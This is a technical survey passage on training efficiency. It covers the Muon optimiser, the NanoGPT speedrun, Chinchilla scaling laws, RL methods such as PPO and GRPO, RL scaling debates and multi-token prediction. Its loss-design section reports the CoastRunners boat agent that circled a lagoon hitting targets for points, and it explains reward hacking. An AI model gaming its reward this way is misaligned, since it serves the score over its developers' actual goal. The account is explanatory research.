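In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, the Muon run also used a larger batch, which grew in stages early in training, so the optimiser was not the only difference. SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, reached a slightly lower training loss than Muon on a third model. The developers of GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all adopted Muon for pretraining.

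### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Jordan hosts, shows how such gains accumulate. Entrants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Under the early 2025 rules listed on Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* page, they may not change the training or validation text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. They may change almost everything else, including the size of the model, although an earlier version of the rules on Ecosyste.ms fixed it at 124 million active parameters.

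The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under 3 minutes in January 2025. Four steps stand out:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon, introduced and then improved | 31.4 | 22.3 | 1.41 |
| Mostly architecture, including query-key normalisation | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Faster attention code with a longer context | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

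Muon took two records to produce the gain that each of the other changes produced in one. Distributing Muon's computation across the chips later gave another factor of 1.16. The optimiser was therefore one of several large contributions, and architecture and faster code contributed at least as much.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. By then the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times faster than at the start. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for a 3.0-fold speedup and ideas invented for the contest for a 1.6-fold speedup. A post by Wang (2026) reported a time of 77 seconds in June.

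These factors measure time, and some of the records saved no FLOP. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* itemises the savings from one period in 2025, when about 9 of the 28 seconds saved came from engineering, such as a faster attention library. Better coefficients for Muon's approximation saved one second. The contest also records only successes, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed. According to a post on Backlist, tuning alone cut the number of steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250, and its author warned that a weak baseline can make any idea look promising.

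The speedrun is a weak guide to what works in larger models. A method that helps a small model for a minute or two may do nothing, or fail, in a run of several months. Jordan thinks some of the tricks, such as a cap on the model's output scores, are unlikely to scale. Only one test of scaling appears alongside the records. In October 2024, a version of the program with 1.5 billion parameters matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense for $233, while the baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The small-scale record at that time was about 3.5 times faster than its baseline. Muon is the clearest case of a method that moved from the speedrun to the largest models, and it did so because other developers retested it at larger scale.

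### Dividing a budget between parameters and tokens

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, doubling the model's size halves the text it can learn from. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

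Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla, disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they found the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute along the training curves, which gave N growing as C^0.50. In another, they fixed the compute, varied the size and located the bottom of the loss curve, for an exponent of 0.49. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

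L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss floor. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives one term that falls as N grows and one that rises. Their sum is smallest when

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

and so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an exponent of 0.46. All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is D = 20N, though 20 is a rounded number. For a model of 175 billion parameters, the paper recommends 3.7 trillion tokens in a table and 4.2 trillion in the text, or 21 and 24 tokens per parameter.

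Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new split between model size and training data directly by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, the tokeniser and the mix of text, so the new split may not account for all of the difference.

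For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the compute was

C = 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If D = 20N, then C = 120N², and GPT-3's training compute would be enough to train a model with N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120), or about 51 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's refit of the DeepMind formula, whose constants appear in Pearce and Song (2024), *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gives an excess loss of 0.191 for GPT-3 and 0.175 for the smaller model. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6, compared with about 2.2 using the original constants. Both are below the factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues assign to the rule in their historical total. The gain again depends on the reference model, because GPT-3 did not follow the older rule exactly. Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted fit, N = 1.6 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64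 × 10¹⁹)^0.88, would have used the same compute to train a model with about 2 trillion parameters.

### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long cosine decay for every model and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. Such losses are worse than those of a run scheduled to end at that point, so short training looked less useful than it was. Later work found that the schedule explains little of the gap.

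Pearce and Song pointed to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute, which left out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers) and the compute of the matching output layer. In a model with 4 layers, a width of 256 and their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embeddings have 13 million parameters and everything else has 3 million. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embeddings are about 6% as large as the rest. Since the omitted share shrinks as models grow, the counted part grows faster than the whole model, and the exponent comes out too high. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla formula with Kaplan and colleagues' model sizes and counting, they got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

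Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained more than 900 models for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the older result and then corrected one choice after another:

| Set-up | Exponent of N |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
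| Learning rate decay matched to each budget | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The original warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so the best small models would have finished training before it ended. The batch of half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to the training budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

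The two studies seem to disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, probably largely because they started from different exponents. Pearce and Song explained the published exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for their large batches, whereas Porian and colleagues began with the unadjusted one.

### Invention or repair

Chinchilla's rule changed how developers chose model size and the amount of training data, but added no new operation to the training program. The earlier choice was based largely on small models, with miscounted compute and too long a warm-up. The correction also contained mistakes. Epoch AI's refit moved the exponent from Chinchilla's third method from 0.46 to 0.51, and the paper's explanation for the gap between that method and the other two did not hold up. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines elements of the earlier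 one and Chinchilla's. On one large set of runs, its prediction errors were about half those of the Chinchilla formula within the range of the fitted data, but only slightly smaller far outside it.

Although the rule corrected an earlier mistake, it does save compute. GPT-3 and Gopher used more compute than their results required, and it took hundreds of training runs to establish this. Whether the gain counts as algorithmic progress depends on what the baseline algorithm is allowed to change. Hernandez and Brown allowed their hypothetical baseline to be scaled up, which includes choosing the model size N and the amount of training data D, so a baseline of that kind would already include the gain. Estimates that use the split between N and D that developers followed at the time count the gain in full.

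The second approach is right for measuring how much more a developer got from a FLOP in 2023 than in 2020, but it is a misleading basis for forecasts because developers can correct a given mistake only once. Muon's gain over a well-tuned AdamW comes from a new method rather than a corrected mistake, because no choice of AdamW's settings produces Muon's update.

### Training past the optimum

Training on 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N) minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but the rule does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Each generated token takes roughly 2N FLOP, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason.

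According to Epoch AI's constants, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as many tokens, about 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 9 × 10²² FLOP, but it would save 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each token it generated. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1,800 tokens for each of a billion users. A model that writes long chains of reasoning, or that generates many attempts during reinforcement learning, reaches that point sooner.

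Developers now train models well past the optimum. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is 100 for each parameter and 1,000 for each of the 3 billion active at a time. Because a mixture of experts has no single value of N, the dense-model rule can't be used to calculate exactly how far past the optimum this is. Training this way also requires enough good text. The supply rarely limits a small model, but a dense trillion-parameter model would need 100 trillion tokens at 100 per parameter.

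## Training method: reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on the result at the end of a task, such as whether a player wins a game or a program passes its tests. Many tasks provide only this result, whereas pretraining has a correct next token to compare with every prediction. Developers first used RL with neural networks mainly for games, and now use it to train language models to work through long problems.

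### The policy gradient

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. An action is a move for a Go program and the next token for a language model, so a language model is itself a policy. The reward is a number received after an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the game or answer, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the average return.

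Backpropagation cannot do this directly, because no differentiable formula connects the parameters to the outcome of a game. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating only the policy's own probabilities. If π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward, the average reward is

J = Σ_a π(a) r(a)

and its gradient with respect to a parameter θ is

∂J/∂θ = Σ_a r(a) · ∂π(a)/∂θ = Σ_a π(a) · r(a) · ∂log π(a)/∂θ

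The second step holds because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. The result is an average over the policy's choices, so a program can estimate it by letting the policy act and multiplying each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action.

Suppose a policy chooses between "left", with a reward of 3, and "right", with a reward of 1. One parameter, θ, sets the probability of left, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for left and −p for right. At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.5 and the average reward is 2. The gradient estimate is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for left and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for right. These average to 0.5, the true gradient. A step with a learning rate of 1 raises θ to 0.5, which raises p to 0.62 and the average reward to 2.24.

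The sample of "right" pushed θ the wrong way because even the worse action earned a positive reward. Subtracting a baseline, here the average reward of 2, fixes this. The estimate becomes 1 × 0.5 for left and (−1) × (−0.5) for right, so both samples give 0.5. The baseline doesn't change the average estimate, because the log-probability gradients average to zero. Researchers call the reward minus the baseline the advantage.

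The update multiplies the gradient of every action in a long sequence by the same number. If a language model writes 5,000 tokens and the final answer is right, the update makes all 5,000 more probable, including any that were useless. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful tokens from the rest.

### PPO and GRPO

The gradient is valid only near the policy that produced the samples. One oversized step can damage the policy, and the next batch of samples then comes from the damaged version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, limits the step. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

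min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ within the given range. Let ε be 0.2. If a good action, with A = 1, has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 but the expression stays at 1.2. Its gradient is zero, so the update pushes no further. If a bad action, with A = −1, has become more probable by the same amount, the expression is −1.3 and the gradient still pushes it back. PPO estimates the advantage with a second network, which learns to predict the return.

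Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the model gives four answers to a question and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model gets right sometimes but not always.

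### Games

DeepMind's DQN (2015) learned a value instead of a policy. Its network estimated Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s, and the program usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Training moved each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next situation. With one network design and one set of settings, DQN played 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score about as well as a professional games tester. Researchers then made many separate improvements, which a later agent, Rainbow, combined.

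AlphaGo Zero, also from DeepMind, learned Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which the network guides towards promising moves.
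2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, usually stronger than p.
3. Gradient descent moves p towards π, and v towards the actual winner z, by lowering the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
4. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

The first run started from random play and lasted three days and 4.9 million games. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated the result against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

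| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, with human games and hand-made features) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Network design accounts for a large part of the progress from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. To isolate its effect, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games, which AlphaGo Zero had already played against itself. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 Elo, and merging the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions added about another 600. Together, these gains make up most of the 1,446-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, although the experiments used different training runs and network sizes. Because all four networks learned from AlphaGo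 Zero's games, the results do not show how well the new designs would have performed with AlphaGo Lee's training.

Self-play also produced a stronger player than training on human games when the architecture was the same. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Using search during play added 2,130 Elo points. This understates the contribution of search, because the raw network reached its rating of 3,055 by learning to imitate search during training.

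AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher, learned Go through self-play. As its network improved, it produced better games to train on, which improved the network further. This was not recursive self-improvement, because the learning procedure stayed the same from the first game to the last. People wrote the search and the loss, and they decided to double the network's depth for the second run.

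The returns also diminish. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player video games, without self-play, and rated them by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in one game and 224 in the other, which means the larger agent did better than the smaller one on about 80% of levels. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before, the opposite of what a recursive process should show. The formulas they fitted to small experiments held at up to 100 times the compute, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP set a record in one of the games, Craftax. The average score was not predictable in this way. They also doubt that every game has such a law, because the best model size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute.

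### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning for language models requires a score for each answer. Mathematics questions with known answers and programming tasks with tests can be scored automatically, as many times as needed. These scores are imperfect rewards, because a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

DeepSeek's R1 report (January 2025) made the method widely known. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without worked solutions to imitate. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Answers also grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, because longer reasoning succeeded more often. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,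 Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute spent on pretraining.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with more RL. R1 reached 79.8% on the same problems. R1-Zero is better evidence of what RL does alone, because R1's training also included supervised learning. But part of R1-Zero's gain comes from using more compute to answer each question, since its answers became about 18 times longer.

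### Scaling reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a counterpart to the pretraining scaling laws. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training questions, the share of new questions answered correctly followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute that gives half of the total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points. When fitted to the first half of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve predicted the second half well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

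The curve distinguishes changes that raised the ceiling from changes that mainly brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. Switching to a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Keeping the chips that generate answers busy while other chips update the parameters mainly sped up training. Early results could mislead, since small batches did better at first but large batches overtook them. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their final recipe, the ceiling barely changed in most cases, which suggests that several components had fixed the same weakness.

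The model that enters RL matters at least as much. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining affects RL in chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves, and then ran RL on puzzles. At equal RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after RL, and models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during it. As the total compute for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. A language model of 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

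Predictions are less reliable outside the training subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and code, then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit the predictions. Mathematics scores followed the predictions, but coding and planning scores did not. The mathematics-only run kept gaining a roughly constant amount per doubling of compute, while the mixed run began to level off towards a ceiling. The two curves look almost identical over a short range, so a developer cannot tell from an early curve how far away the ceiling is.

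### What reasoning models were worth

Developers train reasoning models with RL to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match their scores. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to find the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times the compute. Across benchmarks and model pairs, their central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

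About half of that gain came from the training and half from longer thinking at the time of use, judging by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking. If the split is equal on a logarithmic scale, each half is a factor of about 3. But even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the training half also comes from longer output. The pairs are partly guesses, because the developers have not said which base model each reasoning model was built on. The fit also ignored pretraining improvements between successive GPT models, which probably makes the estimate too low.

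Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is true if the Transformer's gain was a factor of 7.2, as estimated in 2024, but not if it was 352, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Reasoning models were barely better at judging where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, perhaps because a program can't easily score a story.

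Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argued that such gains could not continue for long. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times more compute at the time of use raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Other estimates equate 100 times more pretraining with 1,000 times more compute at the time of use. From these figures, Ord concluded that RL alone would need about a million times more compute to match one jump between GPT generations.

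On this account, the early gains took little extra compute only because RL started from almost nothing. If o1's RL added 1% to the compute used for pretraining, ten times as much RL would add only 10%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord attributed the poor scaling partly to how little information a reward contains. Judging thousands of tokens only as right or wrong provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from, per FLOP, as predicting each token.

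A commenter in the online discussion *How well does RL scale* (2025) found a gap in that explanation: a constant handicap shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope, which flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues. Ord agreed and suggested that the growing length of R1-Zero's answers could be the cause. If length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates. That halves the slope, but a developer could avoid some of the loss by limiting the length of answers. The commenter guessed that RL would need one and a half to two times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord had estimated three times as many.

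Another reply was that the comparison leaves out the purpose of RL. An older model given 100 times longer to think levels off below a newer one, so RL produces results that the older model could not reach with any amount of thinking time. Ord replied that RL does this largely by making long chains of reasoning useful, and that users then pay for those chains every time the model generates them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputed both the slope and the lasting cost. OpenAI's charts have only a few points each, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. A better algorithm can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as plain GRPO, although at much smaller scale. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and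 5 million in December, when it cost about a third as much.

Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore best read as measuring OpenAI's early recipe on one kind of test. His arithmetic about budgets is more reliable, because it depends only on RL having started small, and the ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' curves support the same conclusion for any fixed model and set of tasks. New tasks, better algorithms and stronger base models change those ceilings, so a single curve cannot show the total gain from RL.

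### Adding ability or drawing it out

A model may solve more problems after RL because it has learned something new, or only because it more often produces answers the base model could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

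The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. Trained models did better with one try per problem, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To check that the base model was not just guessing the final numbers, they read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems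 it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution to 24. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

There is less evidence for their further claim, that the base model would already write the trained models' solutions. They compared the probabilities the base model assigned to each set of answers, using 16 answers from each model to only two problems. They also accept that with enough tries even random tokens would contain a solution, so pass@k is evidence of ability only for a stated number of tries.

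In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model, so these substitutions accounted for 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Substituting the base model's own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening, gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. The base model can therefore do most of the reasoning, but it does not reliably pick the better step at important points. With 256 tries, the base model with the trained model's substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so RL had also reduced the variety of the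 model's answers.

The strongest contrary result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which a model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in one family of programming puzzles even with 128 tries each, then solved all of them after RL in several stages. The study used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model's original success rate could still have been, say, one in ten thousand, since 128 tries are too few to rule that out, but going from there to solving every problem is a large change. *KARL* (2026) gives weaker evidence. Its trained agent did better in two tries than the base model did in sixteen, but sixteen tries are too few to show whether the base model would have caught up.

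Cheng and colleagues found that RL both narrowed and widened the range of problems one model could solve. After RL on mathematics, its pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries) fell on AIME 2024 but rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that the base model solved on only 3.8% of single tries. When they sorted answers by strategy, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average against 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 base-model answers to the same question. In the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but also reinforced some wrong ones.

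*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains much of the disagreement. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had included little of the task and the RL questions were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. School and competition mathematics, on which Yue and colleagues relied heavily, are common in pretraining data, while the puzzles used in the studies that found the opposite are rare there. The second condition follows from GRPO's formula, in which a question that the model always or never solves gives no gradient.

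Whether RL draws out an existing ability or creates a new one is also a matter of degree, which depends on how improbable good answers were before training. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a literal sense RL can only make existing possibilities more likely. The same was true of AlphaGo Zero, whose random starting policy could have played any legal game, including a perfect one. But the chance of such a game was practically zero, so it would be odd to say that self-play merely drew out existing skill. If a base model succeeds once in ten tries, RL mostly saves the compute spent on failed tries. If it would succeed once in a million, users could not realistically have found the answer by sampling, and it is reasonable to call the result a new ability.

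## Objective design: loss functions and rewards

PPO and GRPO raise whatever reward the developer supplies, and gradient descent lowers whatever loss the developer writes, so none of them can correct a badly chosen reward or loss. A good deal of trouble comes from confusing the goal (what people want from the system), the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down) and the score (the number people use to judge the finished system).

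OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing ability and put the game into an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

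Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises the written reward in a way that does not serve the goal. The problem did not show up in the benchmark because the benchmark score was also the objective. A separate measure, such as the share of races finished, would have shown it immediately.

### Predicting the next token, hidden tokens or several tokens

The standard loss for pretraining a language model is the cross-entropy of the next token:

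L = −Σ_t log P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

The pretraining loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that after some text the next token is "a" 70% of the time and "b" 30% of the time. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is high each time "b" turns up.

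Masked prediction hides some tokens and predicts them from the text on both sides:

L = −Σ_{t in M} log P(x_t | all tokens outside M)

where M is the set of hidden positions. Google's BERT (2018) used this loss and hid about 15% of the tokens. Seeing both sides helps with tasks such as classifying a finished document. But a masked model does not write text from left to right in any natural way, and each pass through a document trains it on only the hidden positions. Developers can also combine the two losses. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) cites a study in which next-token training followed by masked training beat masked training alone on some tasks.

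Multi-token prediction keeps the left-to-right order but looks further ahead. At each position the model predicts the next n tokens:

L_n = −Σ_t Σ_{i=1..n} log P_i(x_{t+i} | x_1, …, x_t)

With n = 3, the names model would have to predict "i", "n" and "n" after reading "qu". All the predictions share the main body of the network, and each has its own small output head. Proponents argue that next-token training mainly teaches local patterns. A choice that settles the next ten tokens, such as which function to call, has the same weight in the ordinary loss as any other token, although it matters far more than most.

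Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, tested this on code with models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters. They removed one layer from the main body for each head they added, so that the total number of parameters stayed equal. The largest model solved 12% more problems than its next-token counterpart on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The smallest models did worse than theirs. At 7 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the share of problems solved in one try depended on how far ahead the model predicted:

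| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 22.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 30.3% | 22.2% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 33.8% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 30.7% | 20.0% | 3.5% |

Predicting four tokens looks best on two of the three tests and worst on the other. Gloeckle and colleagues also picked each model's sampling temperature from its test scores, which inflates all of these figures. After four passes over the data, one trillion tokens in all, the advantage on MBPP shrank to 2.4 points and the advantage on HumanEval disappeared. Outside code, summaries improved, but the four-token model did worse on multiple-choice benchmarks. On school mathematics, a two-token model led after 200 billion tokens but had fallen behind after 500 billion.

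The method nevertheless became common. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Speed is a large part of the reason. The extra head drafts an additional token, and the full model checks it in the next pass. If the model accepts a fraction *a* of the drafts, each pass yields 1 + *a* tokens on average. DeepSeek found that the model accepted 80% to 90% of drafts, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a 1.8-times speedup, close to what the formula gives.

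The method's effect on the model itself is less certain. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3's ablation ignored the extra training time. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) counts it. In its ablations on a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, one extra head added 7% to the training time and improved benchmark scores significantly, but the next-token loss on unseen text barely changed. Measured by pretraining loss, the extra head therefore has a compute-equivalent gain slightly below 1.

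Teoh argues that the usual multi-token loss also wastes part of its effort. Let p be the probability that the early head gives to some token, q the probability that the ordinary next-token head gives to it later, with more text to go on, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the token occurs and 0 if it does not. The gradient for the early head is proportional to p − x, which splits exactly:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

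If the token occurs and p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, then −0.8 = −0.3 − 0.5. The −0.3 term moves the early head towards what the model will predict once it has seen more text. The −0.5 term is error that remains even with the full context, so a small head working from less text has little chance of learning from it. Removing the −0.5 term turns the loss into a form of distillation, with the model's own later prediction as the teacher. In Teoh's tests on models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered the next-token loss and sped up generation at every size. The largest models are more than a thousand times bigger, and their developers still train the extra heads on the ordinary loss.

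### Bonuses for progress

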